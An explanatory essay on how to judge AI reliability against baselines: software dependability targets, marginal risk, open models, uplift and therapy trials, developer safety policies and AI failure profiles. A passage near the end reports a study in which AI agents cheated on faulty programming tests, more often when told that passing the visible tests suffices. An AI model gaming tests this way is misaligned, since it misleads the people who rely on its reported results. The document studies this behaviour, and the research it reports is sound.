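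Real software often falls short of this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault. In some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, which leaves testers little hope of finding them.

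Software is also harder to test than a bridge. An engineer can put twice the normal load on a bridge and then trust it with ordinary traffic. Programs have no equivalent test, because they usually fail from a particular combination of events.

### Numerical targets and the rule of three

In civil aviation, the usual target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for each critical system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure. An airliner has many critical systems, which helps justify such a strict target for each.

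IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that work continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. For systems that act only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system, the limit is one dangerous failure per 10 demands at SIL 1 and one per 10,000 demands at SIL 4.

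How much testing would show that a system meets such a target? Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

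p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the note-taker wrote 1,500 notes without a serious error, the hospital could be 95% confident that the note-taker's error rate was below 2 per 1,000. The rule also works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant and the test resembles real use. A tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show a rate below one failure in a billion hours.

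| Target | Maximum failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Years with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the aviation test to 34 years, but the test would have to start again whenever somebody changed the program. Targets for failures per demand are much easier to test. Even SIL 4 needs only 30,000 demands without a failure, which a simulator might get through in weeks.

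### Why the strictest targets rest on design evidence

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached the same conclusion about testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times as strict, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

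Littlewood and Strigini treat the problem as one of updating beliefs. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Giving even odds to a billion more hours therefore requires a billion hours of observation. To reach the same odds after only a thousand hours, a tester would have to be nearly convinced of the program's reliability before starting.

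Engineers have tried to get around this by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every team. Showing that these correlated failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem.

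The case for trusting the most critical software therefore rests largely on design evidence: how the developers worked, what they have proved mathematically about the software, how simple its design is, and how closely it resembles earlier successful designs. The aviation industry's software standard prescribed development practices rather than a numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating those errors.

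Littlewood and Strigini think this evidence is insufficient too. If a development method has produced ten successes in ten attempts, someone with no other information should put the chance that the next attempt fails at 1 in 12. A proof can show that a program matches its description, but the description may leave out something about the world. Combining all of this with testing gives more confidence, but not nearly enough to claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

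Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message of their 1993 argument still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but testers then had to worry about whether the simulator was accurate. Engineers still disagreed about what building a system to a given safety integrity level (SIL) showed about its failure rate. Some had cited the 1993 argument to defend the aviation standard, reasoning that regulators cannot demand a demonstration nobody can give. Littlewood and Strigini replied that regulators should then admit how limited their confidence is, and that whether to accept the risk anyway would be a social and political decision.

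One failure in a billion hours is a target, and nobody had measured that rate in the software before it entered service. A critic who compares an AI's measured error rate with that target is comparing a real system with an ideal one, which Demsetz criticized economists for doing. It is fairer to compare the AI with a real program's record, such as the 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 notes from the hospital's template software. Some of those records are very good. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

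### Where a learned model falls short

Developers usually train a model because nobody can write down complete rules for the task. When the task is writing notes on medical consultations, nobody can list every sound that counts as "fifteen" rather than "fifty" in a noisy room, or define exactly which of a patient's remarks belong in the note. The hospital can test a large sample of notes, but it can't check them against a complete list of requirements. It can still specify parts of the job. For example, it could require every note to name each drug prescribed, with the dose, and check this on thousands of recorded consultations.

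Faults are also harder to reproduce. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same recording can produce two different notes. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers may also replace it without the hospital noticing. The hospital can require the vendor to log each input, the model version and the settings, and to keep old versions available. An engineer could then often reproduce a failure, but would still have difficulty finding its cause because no line of code is at fault.

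AI compares worst with conventional software when it needs repair. An engineer who corrects the infusion pump's limit check changes a few lines and can trace what else depends on them. Retraining the note-taker to stop confusing two drug names changes numbers that also affect the rest of its behaviour. The confusion may return when a patient has a different accent, and something that used to work may fail. It is reasonable to demand that the developer keep every known failure as a test and run the whole set before each release. The developer should also measure the error rate again, because a clean record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

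A learned model also offers less design evidence. Its design is too complex to inspect, and a proof needs a precise statement of what the model should do. The safety case therefore has to rely mostly on testing, which can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 uses but not one in a billion. That is enough for the note-taker, since human note-takers make 3 serious errors per 1,000 notes, but it would not be enough for a model with sole control of an aircraft.

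### What it is still reasonable to demand

Much of what an AI product does needs no learned model, and the buyer can insist on the software standard for those parts. For example, if the note-taker has to turn a dose per kilogram into a total dose, it can pass the numbers to ordinary code, though the model still has to pass on the right ones. The model might hardly ever get the calculation wrong itself, but a calculator that was wrong once in 10,000 calculations would be defective, and the hospital can easily have a more reliable one.

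A conventional program can look up a patient by number and display the allergies exactly as stored, so there is little reason to have a model retype them. Access permissions belong in ordinary code too. If that code decides which records the model can open, a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a document the model reads) cannot give an attacker access to the others.

Suppose the AI's 2 serious errors per 1,000 notes consist of 0.3 miscalculated doses, 0.1 details from the wrong patient's record, and 1.6 mishearings and omissions. Ordinary code could prevent nearly all of the dose and wrong-record errors, so the hospital should expect a rate close to zero for these, regardless of how often its clinicians make them. For mishearings and omissions, the clinicians' own error rate is a sensible baseline.

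Conventional software can also limit the harm from the model's remaining errors. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems that don't depend on complex software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to have separate protection. The hospital could add a program that rejects any dose above the drug's maximum. If the AI writes a dangerous overdose once in 10,000 notes, and the program misses one overdose in 1,000, an overdose gets through in only one note in 10 million. But that calculation assumes the two fail independently. If the AI writes down the wrong drug, the program will look up the wrong maximum, and both will fail together.

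### The argument from being sold as software

A buyer could argue that anything sold as software should be as reliable as conventional software, however it works. The vendor chose to sell the product and benefits from the trust that dependable programs have earned. Few people re-add a column of figures that a spreadsheet has totalled, and out of the same habit they may not check an AI's answer on a similar screen.

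Some politicians make a broader version of this argument, comparing AI with products in general. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green.

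The vendor can reply that no conventional program can do the task. Nobody has written rules that turn a rambling consultation into a good medical note. If regulators required an AI to match a program that does not exist, patients would be left with current practice, which may be worse than the AI. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993. They wrote that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, because human surgeons are quite prone to failure. They were much more sceptical about putting new computers into systems that were already safe enough.

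The reply is a good one if it is true, but the hospital should check. The template software produces notes with a quarter of the AI's errors, although a clinician has to listen and tick the boxes. The hospital can use it as the baseline if it mainly wants accurate notes, but the template is not a full substitute if the aim is to give clinicians more time with patients. Even then, the vendor has no excuse for errors that ordinary code could have prevented, or for letting users believe that the notes need no checking.

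### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law will soon give people injured by AI some of the rights they have against makers of other faulty products. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and information as such, including the content of e-books. A vendor might argue that a false medical note is only information, though the directive says that software can cause damage through its execution.

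A product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect", or than the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a survey of what patients actually expect would not settle whether a product meets it. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. A warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, so telling clinicians to check every note would not be a complete defence.

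The directive doesn't specify a human baseline or a failure rate. A manufacturer could presumably offer evidence that its AI makes fewer errors than clinicians, but the test doesn't make that evidence decisive. A product also isn't defective solely because a better one exists, so the template's lower error rate would not be enough to show that the AI is defective. Expectations are higher for especially dangerous products, such as life-sustaining medical devices.

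The directive also addresses some differences between learned models and older programs. Its preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. While the manufacturer controls the software, it cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, or that the product was safe until the manufacturer stopped supplying necessary safety updates. It has a defence if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It is unclear how courts will apply that defence to a model whose failures nobody could have predicted individually.

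Injured people normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be very hard if they had to explain how an AI system works internally. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence it must disclose.

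People can claim for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies that sell AI agents will be liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market before the new rules apply stay under the 1985 rules. Germany passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and the members of parliament who invoked product liability in October want that proposal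 revived. Their centre-right opponents answer that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

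## No system at all, or systems already available

Many people who use AI would otherwise have no professional or well-tested program to help them. Someone with a worrying symptom at two in the morning may ask a chatbot because the alternatives are using a search engine, waking a friend or waiting until the doctor's surgery opens. In such cases, it makes sense to compare the chatbot's failures with what would have happened without it. Regulators can make the same comparison for misuse. If a chatbot gives a criminal useful advice, the harm it adds depends on whether the criminal could easily have got that advice elsewhere.

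### Marginal risk and what people would do instead

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what would exist without it:

marginal risk = R(with the system) − R(without the system)

A negative result means that the system reduces risk. The second term is easy to get wrong, because people who lack one source of help usually turn to another. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they need urgent care, and 30 who need it wrongly stay at home (all figures in this example are invented). Without the chatbot, they would have done one of three things:

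| Alternative | Share of people | Wrongly stay at home, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 50% | 40 |
| Ask a friend | 30% | 50 |
| Phone a nurse | 20% | 10 |

Weighting each rate by its share gives a baseline of 37 per 1,000, so the chatbot's marginal risk is −7 per 1,000. Assuming that everyone would have asked a friend would make it −20, and assuming that everyone would have phoned the nurse would make it +20.

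The answer can also change while the chatbot stays the same. If the health service advertised its nurse line and 60% of people would now phone it, the rate without the chatbot would fall to 23.5 per 1,000 and the marginal risk would be +6.5.

A system can also change how many people attempt something. If a chatbot leaves a would-be fraudster's chance of success unchanged but persuades twice as many people to try, the number of successful frauds doubles. Comparing success rates per attempt would not show the increase.

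### The debate over open models

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through a debate about open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it privately, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already made. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a policy brief that urged people to judge open models relative to closed ones or older technology.

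Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a six-step method. The analyst starts by naming a specific threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, and asks how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

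Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Researchers might show, for example, that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not check whether the same information was already on the internet. Their study then can't show how much the model added, though this omission doesn't prove that the risk is low.

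Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models made this much easier for those without the skill, and users could adapt the models to depict a particular person. The images had already harmed people, and good defences were hard to find. They judged the marginal risk from software that searches for security flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too.

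The verdict on security flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs checking for each generation of models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reported that the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is a closed model, so this doesn't show that the open models of 2024 were dangerous. But nobody could safely reuse the 2024 verdict for an open model with Astra's abilities.

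Analysts still use the method's basic comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and closed models, and reserving the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. It notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. Users can modify an open model and remove its protections, so a comparison on release day leaves out later harm. The framework therefore recommends setting triggers for further evaluation.

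A closed model isn't automatically a safe baseline because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, its safeguards can fail. If attackers can easily get round them, publishing the model's weights adds less risk than it would if the safeguards worked.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Models do well on written biology tests, but those tests leave out the practical skills laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested what novices could do in a real laboratory, with and without AI.

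The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions for the procedures and had to work out which materials to use.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. This group had search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked all the AI tools they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 people had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

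The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

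The interval is so wide because nearly everyone failed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

This trial's failure to detect a benefit from AI doesn't rule one out, because it was not a non-inferiority trial. A regulator could borrow the 20% margin from the Swedish mammography trial and accept the models only if the data ruled out a larger rise in success. The models would fail that test, because the upper end of the interval was 2.62 and would have to be below 1.20.

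Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Even this more sensitive analysis could not rule out a small negative effect.

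These results come from novices using mid-2025 models. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only partway through. In the DNA task, models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which later models may do less often. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but it was easier than they expected, even without AI. So poor information was part of what held people back, and better models could plausibly help with that.

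Users may improve as well. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly if someone connects a model to specialised software or automated laboratory equipment. But participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial doesn't show that even the successful ones could have completed a real project alone.

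The control group represents a world without AI, which is the right baseline for measuring how much AI in general helps a novice. A company releasing one more model in late 2026 needs a different baseline, because a novice without that model could use a competitor's. The marginal risk of that release could be close to zero even if AI in general had made novices far more capable.

### Therapy compared with a waiting list

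Having no system at all can be a very easy baseline to beat, as a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot shows. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their co-authors randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

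Random assignment deals with the objection that many people would have recovered anyway, because such people should be about equally common in both groups. But being on a waiting list can affect how people feel and behave. Someone who expects treatment soon may put off seeing a doctor or making changes at home, and may be disappointed not to have been given the chatbot. People in the chatbot group receive regular attention and expect to improve. They also know which group they are in when they describe their symptoms, which can make their answers more optimistic.

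A waiting-list trial cannot separate these effects from the effect of the therapy. Suppose that symptom scores fall by these amounts over a month (again, the figures are invented):

| Group | Fall in symptom score | Chatbot's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 8 points | – |
| Waiting list | 2 points | 6 points |
| Daily diary app with no therapy | 6 points | 2 points |
| Human therapist | 9 points | −1 point |

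The chatbot looks much better than the waiting list, slightly better than the diary app and slightly worse than a therapist. Comparing it with the diary app would show how much of the benefit came from daily attention and the expectation of getting better. Studies of persuasion that compare an AI's message with no contact at all have a similar problem.

A waiting list is a relevant baseline where patients wait months for treatment. Even then, people outside a trial might look for other help sooner than waiting-list participants who have been promised the chatbot. A health service that wants to replace therapists needs a trial that compares the chatbot with therapists, preferably a non-inferiority trial.

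Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. This is encouraging, because people are likely to abandon a chatbot they distrust, but it describes only users' impressions. The trial had no group treated by therapists, so it could not compare their symptoms with those of Therabot users. A waiting list also gives no standard for judging a chatbot's harmful replies, because people on a waiting list receive no replies. To judge how often a chatbot misses signs of a crisis, the health service would need to know how often therapists miss them.

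### Products already on sale

A regulator can also compare a new product with one that people can already buy. For many medical devices in the United States, the manufacturer gets permission to sell the device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make it less safe or effective. A manufacturer that shows this usually doesn't have to run a full clinical trial.

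The saving is sensible if the older device is well understood and the change is small, such as a new casing for a proven thermometer. But regulators may have approved the older device by comparing it with an even older one. After a long chain of such comparisons, a device can reach patients without anyone having tested its safety and benefits in a large trial. The existing product may not be safe, as van Veen warned about railways.

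The European Union's voluntary code for advanced AI contains a similar shortcut. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drew up its safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid this if it shows that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

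To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must have comparable benchmark results and similar characteristics, such as architecture. A company usually has this information only about its own models, so in most cases it would compare a new model with one of its earlier ones. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that models counted as "similarly safe or safer" are also exempt from a requirement to publish summaries of safety documents. The exemption avoids repeated work on near-identical models, but similar benchmark scores are better evidence of similar abilities than of equally effective safeguards.

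### When a competitor's model becomes the baseline

Some AI companies' safety rules also refer to what is already available. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out the safeguards its models need before they can be released or developed further. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that OpenAI was revising the framework, but OpenAI still applied it when assessing Astra in September.

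Under a section headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

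The last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other in turn, since neither could go below the other. But it lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. If that developer had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could in principle have very weak ones and still be more protective. The main protection against this is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself.

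Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competitors a larger role. The company formerly promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and version 3.4, in effect since July, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

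Anthropic may now defend a decision partly by citing "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how that affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total.

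Competitors can also make Anthropic's requirements stricter. If all the competitors with similarly advanced models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay its models until it can. It also promises to delay them if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, have mixed views of the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

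### How a moving baseline drifts

Small permitted increases can add up when each new release becomes the baseline for the next. If every release uses the whole allowance k in the general acceptance rule, the risk after n releases is:

R(n) = kⁿ × R(0)

If k is 1.1, each release may be 10% riskier than the last. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰), even though no single comparison looks alarming.

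| Increase allowed per release | After 5 releases | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 38 times |

If each update raised the note-taker's rate of serious errors by 10%, the hospital would see that rate go from 2 per 1,000 notes to 3.2 after five updates, above the clinicians' rate of 3, and to 5.2 after ten. Setting k at 1 would forbid these increases in principle, but the hospital might not notice them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 2.2 errors per 1,000 notes, it would need roughly 800,000 notes from each version.

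Drift isn't inevitable. Updates to a note-taker usually aim to reduce errors, and later improvements would cancel out some of the increases. The argument is more worrying for misuse, because each generation of models tends to be more capable, and many of the abilities that make a model useful also make it dangerous.

A developer can reply that releasing a model does no further harm if criminals can already download an equally capable one without safeguards, and that withholding it would deprive honest users of its benefits. This is a good argument when the new model is a substitute for the old one. It is weaker if the new model is cheaper or easier to use, since more people may then misuse it. It is also weaker if the existing model is closed and the new one is open, because the existing model's developer might later improve its safeguards or withdraw it, whereas nobody can withdraw copies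 of an open model.

The reply also doesn't justify the 10% increases. Each of those releases adds more risk than the one before. The tenth adds about 24% of the original risk, because it adds 10% to a much larger total. A company that calls each step negligible is measuring it against a baseline that its own earlier releases helped to raise.

One way to prevent drift is to keep the baseline fixed. With k at 1.1, even the tenth release could then be at most 10% riskier than the original. OpenAI does this in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which is based on how much a model helps a novice "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For novel weapons of this kind, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". Both companies measure some dangerous abilities against a fixed point, but they let competitors'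 behaviour influence how they respond.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure as it ages. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results to recreate an internet without AI, and future researchers will have trouble finding participants who have never learned anything from a chatbot. A fixed baseline is also little help in estimating how much good one company would do by holding back a model when similar ones are already available. To estimate that, the company needs the current baseline, which takes its competitors' models as given. A government setting rules for all companies shouldn't take those models as given, because it may be able to restrict them too.

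## Equal error rates with different kinds of failure

The general acceptance rule compares one average risk with another, which works well if both sides fail in similar ways, as two brands of thermometer might. But an AI and a person can make the same number of mistakes and do very different amounts of harm, because their failure profiles differ. A system's failure profile is the kinds of failures it has, where they cluster, how severe they are and how easily people notice them. Someone who looks only at the average can miss that a driverless car illegally passes stopped school buses, or that a champion-level Go program loses to unusual play.

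### How AI mistakes differ from human ones

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI's mistakes stand out more for their weirdness than for their frequency or severity. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They write that a language model's mistakes come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics, and that the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

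Many safety checks rely on knowing how people tend to fail. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that they don't leave one inside a patient. Rotating copies of a language model would achieve nothing, because they don't get tired.

Newer evidence counts against Schneier and Sanders's January 2025 claim that AI mistakes are spread evenly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every AI reviewer it tested caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, as one would expect of people. So recent models' mistakes cluster, though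 sometimes in places where a person wouldn't think to look for them.

The claim about confidence also looks too broad. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to use tricks to get past the test and to report any task they could not complete. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's successful trick. But reporting a broken test is easier than recognising an error in one's own answer, so this is only weak evidence about confidence in general.

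Schneier and Sanders also noted that small changes of wording can greatly change a model's answer, and this still holds for at least some models. Vaid told some agents that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar group that was not given that sentence. Schneier and Sanders point out that people are sensitive to wording too, which is why pollsters word their questions carefully.

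### Errors that checks miss

An error does less harm if somebody catches it in time. The number that matters is therefore:

errors that get through = error rate × share of errors that checks miss

Suppose reviewers are used to catching their colleagues' mistakes but often overlook a model's (the figures are invented):

| | Error rate | Share that reviewers miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
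| People | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Model | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

The model makes half as many errors as people do, but two and a half times as many reach the public. For the model to do as well as people, reviewers would have to miss no more than 20% of its errors.

The hospital's AI note-taker could lose its advantage in the same way. It makes 2 serious errors per 1,000 notes, and the clinicians who correct its drafts miss 40% of them, leaving 0.8. Clinicians make 3 per 1,000 in their own notes. If a colleague checked those notes and missed only 20% of the errors, 0.6 would remain. The hospital would then get more accurate notes from two clinicians than from the AI and one clinician, but it would have to pay for the extra time.

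Reviewers might miss more of an AI's errors than a person's for several reasons. A rushed clinician may leave a sentence half finished, which prompts the reader to look closely, while an AI can state a wrong dose in perfect prose. Readers also learn where their colleagues tend to make mistakes. Simply believing that work came from an AI can also affect how well people correct it. Teachers corrected an overly harsh score less well when they thought an AI had given it.

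The hospital can measure the miss rate by planting errors, as Litvak did. The best system in that study missed 29 of the 100 errors and the worst missed 70. The planted errors need to resemble the ones the AI makes. If the hospital tests its readers with misspelt drug names, it will learn little about whether they would notice a missing allergy.

If some kinds of error are worse than others, the hospital should do the calculation separately for each kind, multiply each result by the harm that kind of error causes, and add up the products. An AI that makes fewer errors overall can still cause more total harm if its errors tend to be more dangerous.

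### Failures that happen together

Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to make 1,000 decisions a day about which patients need urgent care, and each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, 10 will be wrong each day. The daily total will vary more if errors tend to occur together, as they might if every hospital uses the same model.

Call the number of decisions n, the chance of failure p, and the correlation between any two failures r. A single decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, which measures its spread. If the failures are independent, n decisions contribute np(1 − p). If they are correlated, every decision also contributes r × p(1 − p) for each of the n − 1 others, which gives:

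variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows roughly how far a typical day is from the average:

| Correlation (r) | Average wrong decisions per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 10 | 99 |

If r is 0.1 and one decision is wrong, the chance that any other decision is also wrong rises from 1% to about 11%. Many days might then have no errors, while a few would have a hundred or more. If failures are fully shared, the hospitals get every decision wrong on one day in 100, on average, and every decision right on the other days.

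These three systems are equally safe only if ten times as many errors do ten times as much harm, but a rule based only on averages treats them as equally safe regardless. If staff can correct 50 wrong decisions a day, independent errors will practically never exceed that number, but fully shared errors will about once every hundred days. HSE's separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people reflects a similar concern.

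Correlation also makes test results less informative. An average over n decisions with pairwise correlation r is only as precise as an average over n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. If r is 0.1, an average over 1,000 decisions is only as precise as one over about 10 independent decisions. The rule of three also assumes independent trials, so 1,500 flawless notes are much weaker evidence if most come from similar patients on one ward.

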